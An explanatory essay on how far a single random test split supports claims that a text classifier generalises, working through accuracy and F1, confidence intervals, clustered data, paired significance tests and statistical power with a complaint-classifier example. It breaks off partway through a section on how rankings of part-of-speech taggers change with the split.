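# What a 20 per cent test split can show about generalisation in neural text classification

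## What one test score is taken to show

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. An email may be classed as spam or not spam, a film review as positive or negative, and a research abstract under a subject heading. Most classifiers come from supervised learning, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*. People label a set of documents by hand, and an algorithm learns from these labelled documents how to map a new document to its correct class. In research the algorithm is now usually a neural network. In the mid-2010s it was often an LSTM, which processes a text word by word. Since BERT appeared in 2018 it has more often been a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on the labelled texts of their own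 task.

A classifier is useful for texts that nobody has labelled. To find out how well it will do on them, researchers keep some labelled texts out of training and score the trained classifier on those. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) find many of the principles of this practice in Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters. They date its rise to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, adopted scoring on unseen data for the projects it funded. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) write in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades the only common requirement in natural language processing (NLP) was that training and test data differ, and that researchers typically met it by splitting one dataset at random.

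Many authors conclude directly from a high score on such a split that their model generalises well. How much the score supports that conclusion depends on what "generalises" means, and the word covers at least three different claims.

### From labelled texts to a score

In many small studies, researchers collect and label a few hundred or a few thousand texts, then divide them at random, which is called a random split. The network learns its weights from 80 per cent of the texts, the training set. The researchers keep the other 20 per cent, the test set, out of training and use it to score the finished model. More careful researchers also set aside a validation set, which NLP papers often call a development set. They use it to choose settings such as the learning rate, or when to stop training, so that the test set plays no part in those choices.

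Then they train the network once. A number called the random seed controls the chance involved in training. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, explains that the seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, which typically sets the network's initial weights. The generator may also determine which units to disable during training (a technique called dropout) and which training texts to group into each small batch. With another seed, the same code and training texts generally yield a somewhat different classifier. Finally, the authors report accuracy or F1 on the test set and conclude that the model generalises.

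Suppose a group has labelled 1,000 customer messages, where "positive" means that the message is a complaint. They train on 800 and test on 200, of which 40 are positive. The results on the test set look like this:

| | Really positive | Really negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "positive" | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Classifier answers "negative" | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

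Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real positives that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low.

accuracy = (36 + 152) / 200 = 0.94

precision = 36 / 44 ≈ 0.82

recall = 36 / 40 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 72 / 84 ≈ 0.86

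An accuracy of 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that labels every message "negative" gets 160 of the 200 right, or 80 per cent. The fair comparison is therefore between the network's 12 mistakes and the rule's 40. F1 shows that the rule is useless, since it finds no complaints and scores zero.

Accuracy also depends on how common each class is in the dataset, as Opitz (2024) stresses in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. The classifier in the example is right on 90 per cent of complaints and 95 per cent of other messages. With the same rates, if complaints made up 5 per cent of the messages instead of 20, its accuracy would barely change, to just under 95 per cent, and the rule that always answers "negative" would do slightly better. Precision would fall to 0.49 and F1 to 0.63, because the false alarms from the larger negative class would outnumber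 the complaints it finds. If the group collected its messages in a way that made complaints unusually common, as is natural when studying complaints, the F1 of 0.86 will not carry over to the company's ordinary inbox.

A paper that reports "F1 = 0.86" and one that reports "F1 = 0.94" may describe the same classifier tested on the same 200 texts, because "F1" can refer to several figures. In this example, F1 is 0.86 for the positive class and 0.96 for the negative class. The plain average of the two, called "macro F1", is 0.91, and the average weighted by class size, called "weighted F1", is 0.94. Opitz points out that papers also use "macro F1" for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Here they agree to two decimals.

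### Three claims in one word

Each of the three claims is about a population, the whole body of texts from which the dataset is treated as a sample. For the complaint classifier, the population might be every message that customers of this company sent last year, or every message that customers of any company might send. A random split makes the 200 test texts a fair sample of the 1,000, but whether the 1,000 are a fair sample of the population depends on how the group collected them.

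The most modest thing that "generalises" can mean is that this trained model will do as well on new texts from the same population. A trained model is one fixed classifier, the product of a single training run. Call it h, and let (X, Y) be a text and its correct label, drawn at random from the population. Its true accuracy is the probability of a correct answer:

A(h) = P( h(X) = Y )

Measuring A(h) would require labelling the whole population. The group instead has the test accuracy Â(h), the fraction of its m = 200 test texts that the classifier labels correctly. A company that plans to install this particular classifier cares about A(h) and has little reason to care about the classifiers that other runs might have produced.

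Most readers of a research paper will train their own network, using the paper's architecture and settings and roughly the same amount of data, rather than install the published one. They therefore care most about whether the training procedure reliably yields good classifiers. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) distinguish between the procedure, which they call a "learning approach", and a "model", which is one particular configuration of weights, in NLP. They argue that a significance test on a test set can only check whether one specific model is likely to beat another on the whole population, so it does not show that the winning model's learning approach is better.

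Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, put the distinction in formal terms. The performance of a procedure is an average of A(h) over everything that could have come out differently:

A(procedure, n) = average of A(h) over all training sets of n texts and all random choices in training

They count the search for good settings as part of the procedure because its result also depends partly on luck. The statisticians Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, separate the same two quantities, using error instead of accuracy. They say the error of the one fitted model matters most to a practitioner who deploys it, while the average error of the fitting algorithm may matter to a researcher who compares algorithms.

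A training procedure can have a good average score without being reliable. It can average 94 per cent by scoring close to 94 on every run, or by scoring 97 in nine runs out of ten and 67 in the tenth. Someone who trains once cannot tell from the single score which kind of procedure they have.

The most ambitious reading of a test score is that the model will also work on texts from other sources or periods, or with other phrasings. Such texts are called out-of-distribution because they come from a different population than the training texts, while in-distribution texts come from the same one. Some researchers reserve the word "generalisation" for this claim, as Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) do explicitly in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. One of their results shows why an unqualified "it generalises" is hard to interpret. They fine-tuned OPT 30B, an openly available language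 model with 30 billion parameters, on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over three runs, the model averaged 96.1 per cent on other SNLI pairs and 86.0 on MNLI, a dataset for the same task that covers a wider range of genres. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, it averaged 49.7, where guessing gives 50. An author with only the SNLI score, or with the SNLI and MNLI scores, could reasonably have written that the model generalises well.

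*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival definition without accuracy, in which a language model generalises if its output stays consistent when the same input is reworded. This consistency is worth measuring, but a random split does not measure it, since the test set normally contains each message in only one wording. Stability cannot replace accuracy for a classifier, however, because the rule that always answers "negative" is perfectly stable under rephrasing and never finds a complaint.

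Hupkes and colleagues report that NLP has no real agreement on which kind of generalisation matters, so it would be unfair to accuse researchers of misusing a settled term. A problem arises when the evidence supports one kind of generalisation and the conclusion is about another, because one claim can be true when the other is false. An erratic training procedure can produce an excellent classifier in a lucky run, and a dependable procedure can produce classifiers that all fail on next year's messages.

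### What the held-out score supports

A held-out score bears most directly on the claim about the trained model, and there it has a sound basis. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, explains it by swapping texts. Replace one of the 200 test messages with a fresh message from the same population. The classifier stays exactly as it was, because nothing in it depended on the old message. Before anyone looks at either message, then, its chance of getting the fresh one right is the same as its chance of getting the old one right. It follows that, averaged over all the test sets the group might have drawn, the test accuracy of a fixed classifier equals its true accuracy:

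E[ Â(h) ] = A(h)

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Accuracy on the training texts is not unbiased, because swapping a training text can change the classifier. Seldin gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training text. It makes no mistakes on its training texts, however bad it is on other texts, because each training text is most similar to itself.

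An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. A test set of one text gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but its score is always either 0 or 100 per cent. The argument holds exactly for accuracy because accuracy is an average over texts. F1 is a ratio of counts, so its average over small test sets can differ a little from its population value, and the difference shrinks as the number of positives grows.

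Some groups score a classifier trained on 800 texts, then retrain on all 1,000 before release. The 94 per cent is then the score of the earlier classifier, not the released one. Bates and colleagues studied this kind of refitting for linear regression and concluded that the extra uncertainty is no cause for practical concern. Retraining a neural network adds random variation of its own, so their conclusion applies only in part.

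If the group did not choose its training texts or seed from several candidates, then 94 per cent is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's average accuracy with 800 training texts. This is a point in favour of the simple recipe. But a single run cannot show how much accuracy varies between runs, which is what "reliably" refers to.

The score supports a conclusion about texts from outside the collection only when combined with a further premise. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's general account, a measurement and a set of assumptions together imply an inference, and whoever draws the inference has to supply evidence for the assumptions. They say a score has internal validity when it soundly measures expected performance on the population behind the test data, and external validity when it holds up under relevant changes to the data or the task. A random split can contribute to internal validity,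 but it offers no evidence about external validity because every test text comes from the same collection as the training texts.

Even the claim about the trained model holds only if several conditions are met. The test texts must be independent draws from the population that the claim names. They must not have been used to train the model, choose its settings or stopping point, or decide which of several results to report; Seldin insists that calling some data a test set does not make it one. No information may leak between the training and test sets, for instance through duplicate messages. The labels must be correct, or else the score measures agreement with the labellers. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the test set must be large enough for the score to lie near the true value, which concerns confidence intervals rather than bias.

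## How precisely a test set of a given size measures accuracy

The complaint classifier got 188 of its 200 test messages right. On another 200 messages from the same population, it might have got 184 or 192 right. Its average score over all such samples equals its true accuracy. The group has only one sample, so it needs to know how far the score on a single sample typically is from the true accuracy.

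### The standard error of an accuracy

Count each correct answer as 1 and each mistake as 0, and let p be the classifier's true accuracy. Over the whole population, the average of these ones and zeros is p. Their variance, meaning the average squared distance from p, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of correct answers in n independent texts has variance n × p(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the standard deviation of the score over repeated test sets:

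SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The group does not know p, so it uses its test accuracy instead, which gives √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula fitted the spread of scores in real experiments well.

The formula for the standard error uses the number of test texts, not their share of the dataset. Twenty per cent of 1,000 texts and 2 per cent of 10,000 texts are both 200 texts, and at the same accuracy both give a standard error of 1.7 points. Twenty per cent of 250 texts is only 50, which doubles the standard error. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many test texts. The 80/20 ratio does matter for training, because it determines how many texts the network can learn from and therefore how good the classifier can become.

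A small test set also makes the score coarse. Each of the 200 messages is worth half a percentage point. Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026) classify brain scans rather than texts in *Beyond Anatomy*, but the same arithmetic applies. They report 95.0 per cent accuracy on 60 test subjects, where each prediction is worth 1.67 points. They also report 84.0 per cent for another model and point out that no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives that figure (50 gives 83.3 and 51 gives 85.0). Readers can run the same check on any paper that states the size of its test set.

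### Intervals for 188 correct out of 200

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For the complaint classifier, the Wald interval is 90.7 to 97.3 per cent.

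The Wald interval is unreliable when the test set is small and the score is high. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples from populations with a known true value and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. When the true value was 95 per cent and each sample had 10 texts, the Wald interval contained the true value in 40 per cent of samples. A classifier with that accuracy gets all 10 texts right about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100 per cent and misses the true value.

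E. B. Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It keeps every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, and it computes the standard error from the candidate value instead of the score. Solving for the two end points gives, with p̂ for the observed accuracy and z = 1.96:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 188 correct out of 200, Wilson's interval is (0.950 ± 0.034) / 1.019, or 89.8 to 96.5 per cent. It extends further below 94 than above it because the scores of a 90 per cent classifier vary more than those of a 97 per cent classifier, so the weaker one is more likely to score 94 by chance. Agresti and Coull later simplified the method by adding two correct and two wrong answers to the results and then computing the Wald interval, which gives 89.7 to 96.6 per cent here. Anglin recommends their method as the default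 for its simplicity and considers Wilson's interval a reasonable alternative.

The table shows how precisely test sets of different sizes measure an accuracy of 94 per cent. The last column gives a cruder bound, which is explained below.

| Test texts | Correct | Standard error (points) | Wilson interval (per cent) | Hoeffding margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 3.4 | 83.8 to 97.9 | ± 19.2 |
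| 100 | 94 | 2.4 | 87.5 to 97.2 | ± 13.6 |
| 200 | 188 | 1.7 | 89.8 to 96.5 | ± 9.6 |
| 500 | 470 | 1.1 | 91.6 to 95.8 | ± 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 940 | 0.8 | 92.4 to 95.3 | ± 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 0.2 | 93.5 to 94.4 | ± 1.4 |

Whether 200 texts are enough depends on what the group wants to claim. The whole interval lies far above 80 per cent, the accuracy of always answering "negative", so the test set is easily large enough to show that the network has learned something. But it gives only a rough estimate of how many mistakes to expect. The result is compatible with error rates from 3.5 to 10.2 per cent, and the difference would matter a good deal to a company that has to correct the mistakes by hand.

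The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, so its coverage is only roughly 95 per cent. In Anglin's simulations, coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95 per cent, but it fell to 89 per cent in the worst case, with 11 texts and a true value of 95 per cent. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its lower end is the accuracy at which 188 or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its upper end is the accuracy at which 188 or fewer would have that probability. The result is 89.8 to 96.9 per cent, which is slightly wider than the Wilson interval, but the method's coverage never drops below 95 per cent as long as the texts are independent.

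Hoeffding's inequality also gives a guarantee, and it does so without using the binomial distribution at all. For the average of any n independent quantities between 0 and 1, it limits the probability of landing ε or more from the expected value:

P( |Â − A| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Seldin proves the inequality and solves it for each of its three quantities. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ), which is 9.6 points at n = 200. For a score of 94 per cent, the interval therefore runs from 84.4 to 100 per cent. The margin is so wide because it has to hold for every possible distribution and ignores that scores near 94 vary less than scores near 50. A margin of 2 points requires about 4,600 texts by this formula, compared with about 540 by the standard error. The inequality is valuable in learning theory and for scores that give partial credit. For plain accuracy,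 the Clopper-Pearson interval offers the same guarantee and is much narrower.

If the classifier had made no mistakes on the 200 messages, the Wald interval would run from 100 to 100 per cent. The lower Clopper-Pearson limit solves p²⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 98.2 per cent, and the lower Wilson limit is 98.1 per cent. By an approximation called the "rule of three", the error rate after n messages without a mistake is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is a one-sided limit, so its bound on the error rate is slightly lower, at 1.5 per cent for 200 messages. A perfect score on 200 messages is thus compatible with well over a thousand mistakes in the next 100,000.

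### Recall, precision and F1

The classifier's recall of 90 per cent is based on only 40 complaints, so its Wilson interval runs from about 77 to 96 per cent. Its precision of 82 per cent is based on the 44 messages it labelled as complaints, and the interval is 68 to 90 per cent. The group set out to find complaints, but the interval for recall is nearly three times as wide as the one for accuracy on the same test set. If only 5 per cent of messages were complaints, a test set of 200 would hold about 10, and finding 9 out of 10 would give a recall interval of 60 to 98 per cent.

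F1 is harder because it is not a share of a fixed number of texts. Researchers usually turn to the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets by drawing from the old one. For the complaint classifier it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 messages at random from the 200 test messages, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute F1 on this resample, using the classifier's existing answers.
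3. Repeat a thousand times or more, sort the F1 values, and take the range that holds the middle 95 per cent.

For the observed F1 of 0.86, this gives about 0.77 to 0.93. The method needs no formula and works equally well for macro F1. But it can only resample the mistakes in the test set, so if the test set has unusually few, the resamples will too. Anglin tested the method on simulated data with 10 per cent positives. With 30 to 100 texts, intervals meant to contain the true F1 in 95 per cent of samples rarely did so in even 90 per cent, and coverage was often still too low with 100 to 300 texts.

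Anglin's remedy resembles the Agresti-Coull interval. Before resampling, the researcher adds one invented text to each of the four cells of the results table: one complaint found, one complaint missed, one false alarm and one message correctly not flagged. In the simulations this almost always restored coverage to about 95 per cent. For the complaint classifier it moves the interval to about 0.75–0.92.

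An analytic interval for F1 takes only a few lines to derive, although Anglin writes that none is readily available. F1 ignores the 152 messages that the classifier correctly did not flag. Of the remaining 48, 36 are complaints it found and 12 are mistakes, so the share of successes is s = 36/48 = 0.75. This is an ordinary proportion, with a Wilson interval of 0.61 to 0.85. F1 equals 2s/(1 + s), and putting the end points into this formula gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.92, close to the corrected bootstrap. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) compares four methods and recommends the two based on Wilson's test for test sets of 100 texts or fewer, where the Wald method's coverage is far too low.

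### Several texts from one author

All of these calculations treat the test texts as independent. Seldin stresses that without independence, an average may never converge to its expected value, however many observations it includes. In the extreme case of a test set made up of 200 copies of one message, the score would be either 0 or 100 per cent, and the group would learn no more than from a single copy.

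Real collections are milder versions of this. A customer who writes sarcastically may fool the classifier in every message, while another who always opens with "I wish to complain" never does. The same thing happens with sentences from one document or with remarks by one therapist. Survey statisticians measure the resemblance by the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between authors. With B texts per author, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

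design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which replaces n in the Wilson formula. Anglin also corrects for the number of authors, because a few authors give only a rough estimate of how much authors differ. The correction multiplies the effective size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of authors minus one.

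If ρ = 0.1 and the 200 messages come from 40 customers who wrote 5 each, the design effect is 1.4. After both corrections, the test set is equivalent to about 134 independent messages, and the interval for an accuracy of 94 per cent widens slightly, to 88.6–96.9 per cent. If the messages instead come from 10 customers who wrote 20 each, the design effect is 2.9. After the same corrections, the test set is equivalent to only about 52 independent messages, and the interval is 84.0–97.9 per cent.

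In Anglin's simulation with 5 to 50 authors, about 30 texts from each and a true value of 90 per cent, Agresti-Coull intervals without the correction contained the true value only about 65 per cent of the time. With 20 authors, the fully corrected intervals contained it 94.7 per cent of the time. Similarly, a bootstrap for F1 must resample authors instead of texts. With about 3 texts per author, it is enough to keep all the texts of each sampled author. With about 30, Anglin found that this made the intervals too narrow, and that it was better to resample the texts within each sampled author as well.

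The correction applies to claims about new authors, because the authors in the test set are then themselves a sample. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole simulated population, instead of drawing authors first and then their texts, the uncorrected intervals had about the right coverage. A company that will only classify messages from the same customers, and whose test set is a random sample of those messages, can use the simple formula. The correction widens the interval but does not change the score. If the network has learned the test authors' habits from their other messages in the training set, the score will still be too high for a claim about new authors.

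### How many test texts to label

A group can settle all this before it starts labelling. Anglin calculates how many observations bring the margin of a 95 per cent Agresti-Coull interval down to a chosen size:

| True value (per cent) | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80 | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90 | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95 | 31 | 93 | 314 |

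These are the numbers of test texts needed to measure accuracy. To measure recall, that many of the test texts must be positive, and plans tend to get this wrong. A group that expects a recall of 90 per cent and wants to know it to within 5 points needs 145 complaints in its test set. If a fifth of its messages are complaints, it has to test on 725 messages, which means labelling 3,625 if it uses an 80/20 split. If only 5 per cent are complaints, it needs 2,900 test messages and 14,500 in all. A weaker classifier requires even more, as the upper rows show, so it is safer to plan for a lower recall than the group hopes for.

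When labelling is expensive, it is better to label texts from new authors than more texts from the same ones. With 400 texts, ρ = 0.1 and a true value of 90 per cent, Anglin calculates a margin of 4.3 points if each author contributes 10 texts and 9.3 points if each contributes 50.

### Comparing two models on the same texts

Many papers use their test set to show that a new model beats an old one. Suppose the group's earlier classifier gets 182 of the same 200 messages right, or 91 per cent, against 188 for the new one. The separate Wilson intervals are 86.2 to 94.2 per cent and 89.8 to 96.5 per cent. Their overlap does not settle whether the new model is better, because both models classified the same messages. An easier batch would have raised both scores and left the difference between them about the same.

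McNemar's test, published in 1947, makes use of this pairing. It ignores every message that both models got right or both got wrong, since those cannot show which is better. Say the two models differ on 14 messages: on 10 only the new model is right, and on 4 only the old one. If the models were equally accurate in the population, each of these disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 10 or more heads in 14 tosses is

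(1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 1,471 / 16,384 ≈ 0.09

Doubling this probability, to allow for an equally lopsided result in favour of the old model, gives an exact p-value of about 0.18. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so a 3-point lead on 200 messages is far from significant. The standard error of the lead is √( (d − Δ²)/n ), where Δ is the lead, d is the share of texts on which the models disagree, and n is the number of texts. Here the standard error is √( (0.07 − 0.03²)/200 ) ≈ 0.019, and the 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from −0.6 to +6.6 points.

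The p-value depends on how many messages the models disagree on, as well as on their two accuracies. If the models had disagreed on only 6 messages and the new one had been right on all of them, the lead would again be 3 points, but the exact p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. A reader who has only the two scores cannot run the test, so authors have good reason to publish their models' answer to every test text.

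The test comes in several versions. The usual approximation compares (10 − 4)²/(10 + 4) = 2.57 with a chi-squared distribution and gives p = 0.11, or 0.18 with a common correction for small counts. The "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.12. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared these three versions, the exact version and a paired bootstrap in simulations with 500 texts. All five kept the rate of false alarms within 1.1 points of the intended 5 per cent, but the exact and corrected versions were slightly less likely to detect a real difference. The choice seldom matters unless the p-value is close to the threshold. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, Kotawala found that a gap of 0.46 points between two language models had a p-value of 0.049 by the chi-squared version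 and 0.054 by the exact one. A researcher should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026), in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, used a single 80/20 split and scored 19 models on 546 descriptions of symptoms, each belonging to one of five medical specialties. The best fine-tuned model, a multilingual relative of BERT called XLM-RoBERTa, reached 86.3 per cent. A support vector machine, an older method that needs much less computation and here used word and letter frequencies, reached 85.0 per cent. XLM-RoBERTa alone was right on 38 descriptions and the support vector machine alone on 31, which gives p = 0.47. The two are statistically indistinguishable on this test set, as Ali and colleagues say, but that does not mean they are equally good. The counts put the 95 per cent interval for XLM-RoBERTa's lead at −1.7 to +4.3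 points, so it may well have an advantage that a hospital would want.

The same study also shows why overlapping intervals are a poor guide. The intervals of Gemini and Grok, two large language models that the team prompted without any training, overlap by about three points. Yet Gemini alone was right 17 times and Grok alone 6 times, which gives a p-value of 0.035. Ali and colleagues still do not call this difference significant, because they ran four such tests and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next smallest by three, and so on. The p-value for Gemini and Grok was the second smallest, so its corrected value is 0.10.

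### Statistical power and exaggerated leads

A significance test can wrongly indicate a difference between equally good models, or it can miss a real one. Statistical power is the probability that the test will detect a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for at least 80 per cent. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, recommended that NLP researchers calculate power before building or choosing a test set, as medical researchers do before a clinical trial, and noted that hardly anyone in the field did.

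In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, published the same year, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) used simulation to measure how much this neglect mattered. The researcher first guesses the new model's true lead in accuracy and the share of texts on which the two models will agree. These guesses determine how often only the new model is right and how often only the old one is. A computer then draws thousands of artificial test sets with those probabilities and runs McNemar's test on each. The power is the share of these tests that find a significant difference in the right direction.

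In one worked example, a new model is truly 2 points more accurate than an old one, the two agree on 90 per cent of texts, and the test set has 500 texts. The new model alone is then right on 6 per cent of texts and the old model alone on 4 per cent. The power is about 25 per cent, so about three in four such experiments would miss the improvement. With 2,000 texts, the power rises to nearly 80 per cent. If the models agreed on 97.5 per cent of texts, 500 texts would be enough to reach that power.

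The quarter of experiments that do reach significance overestimate the lead. With about 50 disagreements in 500 texts, a result becomes significant at a split of roughly 32 to 18, which is a lead of 2.8 points, while the true lead is 2. Card and colleagues found that the significant results in this example exaggerated the lead by a factor of 1.9 on average, giving nearly 4 points instead of 2. With 2,000 texts the factor falls to 1.1. If researchers mainly publish significant leads, published leads from small test sets will therefore tend to be too large, even when the p-values are correct. With very low power, some significant results even favour the worse model.

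Card and colleagues applied this to GLUE, a collection of language tasks on which researchers were then ranking BERT and its successors. For each task they estimated the smallest lead over the best model of May 2020 that a test would detect with 80 per cent power. They did not know how often future models would agree with the current best, so they predicted it from the answers of ten existing ones. On the three smallest test sets, the average improvement that papers claimed was well below what the test set could reliably detect:

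| GLUE task | Average claimed lead (points) | Smallest detectable lead (points) | Test texts | Best accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 1.72 | 5.26 | 147 | 94.5 |
| MRPC | 0.63 | 1.62 | 1,725 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1,821 | 97.2 |

The MRPC and SST-2 test sets are almost the same size, but SST-2 can detect a smaller difference in accuracy. Two models that are both right 97 per cent of the time can disagree on only a small share of examples, so the difference between their scores varies less by chance. Card and colleagues estimated that 46 per cent of 57 claims of improvement on GLUE came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about half would have passed a significance test, which most of the papers had not reported.

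A large test set has the opposite weakness. Zhu and colleagues point out that even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough data, so significance is not evidence that a difference matters in practice. Few users would notice a lead of 0.11 points, but Card and colleagues estimate that QQP, the largest GLUE task, could detect one with its 390,965 test items.

Test sets are still too small for many of the comparisons people make with them. Kotawala examined the ten leading models on one public ranking for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for a test set of that size to detect with 80 per cent power. When the calculation allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject, six of the nine gaps were too small.

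Kotawala also gives a formula that replaces the simulation when the measure is accuracy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Because the formula uses the pairing, it usually gives a far smaller number of texts than a formula for models tested on separate samples. In a typical comparison among the 40 that Kotawala examined, the number was less than half as large. Some popular calculators only handle separate samples, and Kotawala shows that a common way of adapting their output to paired data gives half the correct number. If the complaint group expects its next model to score 3 points higher than the current one and to disagree with it on 7 per cent of messages, the formula gives about 600 test messages, three times as many as the group has.

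## What happens when the data are split again

The interval of 89.8 to 96.5 per cent for the complaint classifier reflects only the chance variation from drawing 200 test messages, with the classifier held fixed. If the group shuffles its 1,000 messages and splits them again, it also trains on a different 800 and gets a different classifier. Two random 80/20 splits of 1,000 texts share, on average, 640 training texts and 40 test texts. The score may change because the new test messages are easier or harder, because the new classifier is better or worse, or for both reasons.

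Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write the variance of a single score as a sum of these two sources. For accuracy it comes to

variance of the score = average of p(1 − p)/n + variance of p

where p is the true accuracy of the trained classifier, which now differs from one training set to the next. If the true accuracies of the complaint classifiers have a standard deviation of 1 point, a score on fresh data has a standard deviation of √(1.7² + 1²) ≈ 2.0 points instead of 1.7.

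How much the training texts matter depends heavily on the learning method. Well before BERT, Krymolowski measured their effect in *Using the Distribution of Performance for Studying Statistical NLP Systems and Corpora* by changing the training sentences and keeping the test sentences fixed. Each system had to find simple noun phrases in newspaper text, and each training run left out a different fifth of the training data. The standard deviation of recall was 0.14 points for a system that memorises word-class patterns and 1.03 points for a network of linear classifiers with nearly the same average recall.

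### A thousand splits of 200 tweets

In 2019 Anastasopoulos and Whitford published a guide to machine learning for researchers in public administration. Their worked example was a classifier for identifying tweets from US federal agencies that concern the agency's moral reputation, for instance by presenting the agency as honest or compassionate. They labelled 200 tweets, 82 of them as positive, then trained the classifier on a random 140 and tested it on the other 60. They reported a precision of 0.867, then used the classifier to label 26,402 further tweets and compare the agencies.

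Using the public code and data, de Vos and Verberne (2021) reproduced the result exactly in *Small data problems in political research*. They then changed only the random seed for the split, using every value from 1 to 1,000. Precision ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.14. They give the average as 0.67 in their text and 0.69 in their table. Only 6 of the 1,000 splits matched or beat the published figure. Average recall was 0.30 and average F1 was 0.40, so the typical classifier missed most of the tweets it was meant to find.

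Only six of the 1,000 splits reached 0.867 or above, whereas a normal distribution with that average and standard deviation would put 80 to 100 there. Either the distribution is very skewed or one of the reported figures is slightly wrong. In both cases, the published precision was well above what this procedure usually achieves on these tweets.

The classifier was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees that used word counts, not a neural network, and some of its problems were specific to it. Preprocessing removed common words and any word that appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of the tweets, leaving 70 of 1,473 distinct words. As a result, 15 per cent of the labelled tweets and a quarter of the unlabelled ones had no words left. The published classifier labelled all of these empty unlabelled tweets as being about moral reputation. When de Vos and Verberne tried six other ways of preparing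 the texts, with 1,000 splits each, the median precision stayed between 0.59 and 0.71, and precision still varied widely between splits. A pretrained language model would not discard rare words like this, and might learn more from 140 tweets.

Even a better model would still have been measured imprecisely on such a small test set. Sixty test tweets contain about 25 positive ones. At a recall of 0.30 the classifier finds seven or eight of them, and at a precision of 0.69 it labels about 11 tweets positive in all. The standard error of a precision of 0.69 measured on 11 tweets is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 11) ≈ 0.14, the same as the standard deviation across the 1,000 splits. A spread of about this size would therefore have appeared even if every split had produced an equally good classifier, though de Vos and Verberne attribute it to an unstable model. Their conclusion that 200 tweets were too few holds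 under either explanation.

### Rankings that change with the split

Larger datasets give steadier scores, but researchers also use them to detect smaller differences. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word of a sentence with its part of speech. For years, researchers had compared taggers on one fixed split of Wall Street Journal articles, about 80 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick ran six taggers published between 2000 and 2018. On the fixed split they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was significant by McNemar's test.

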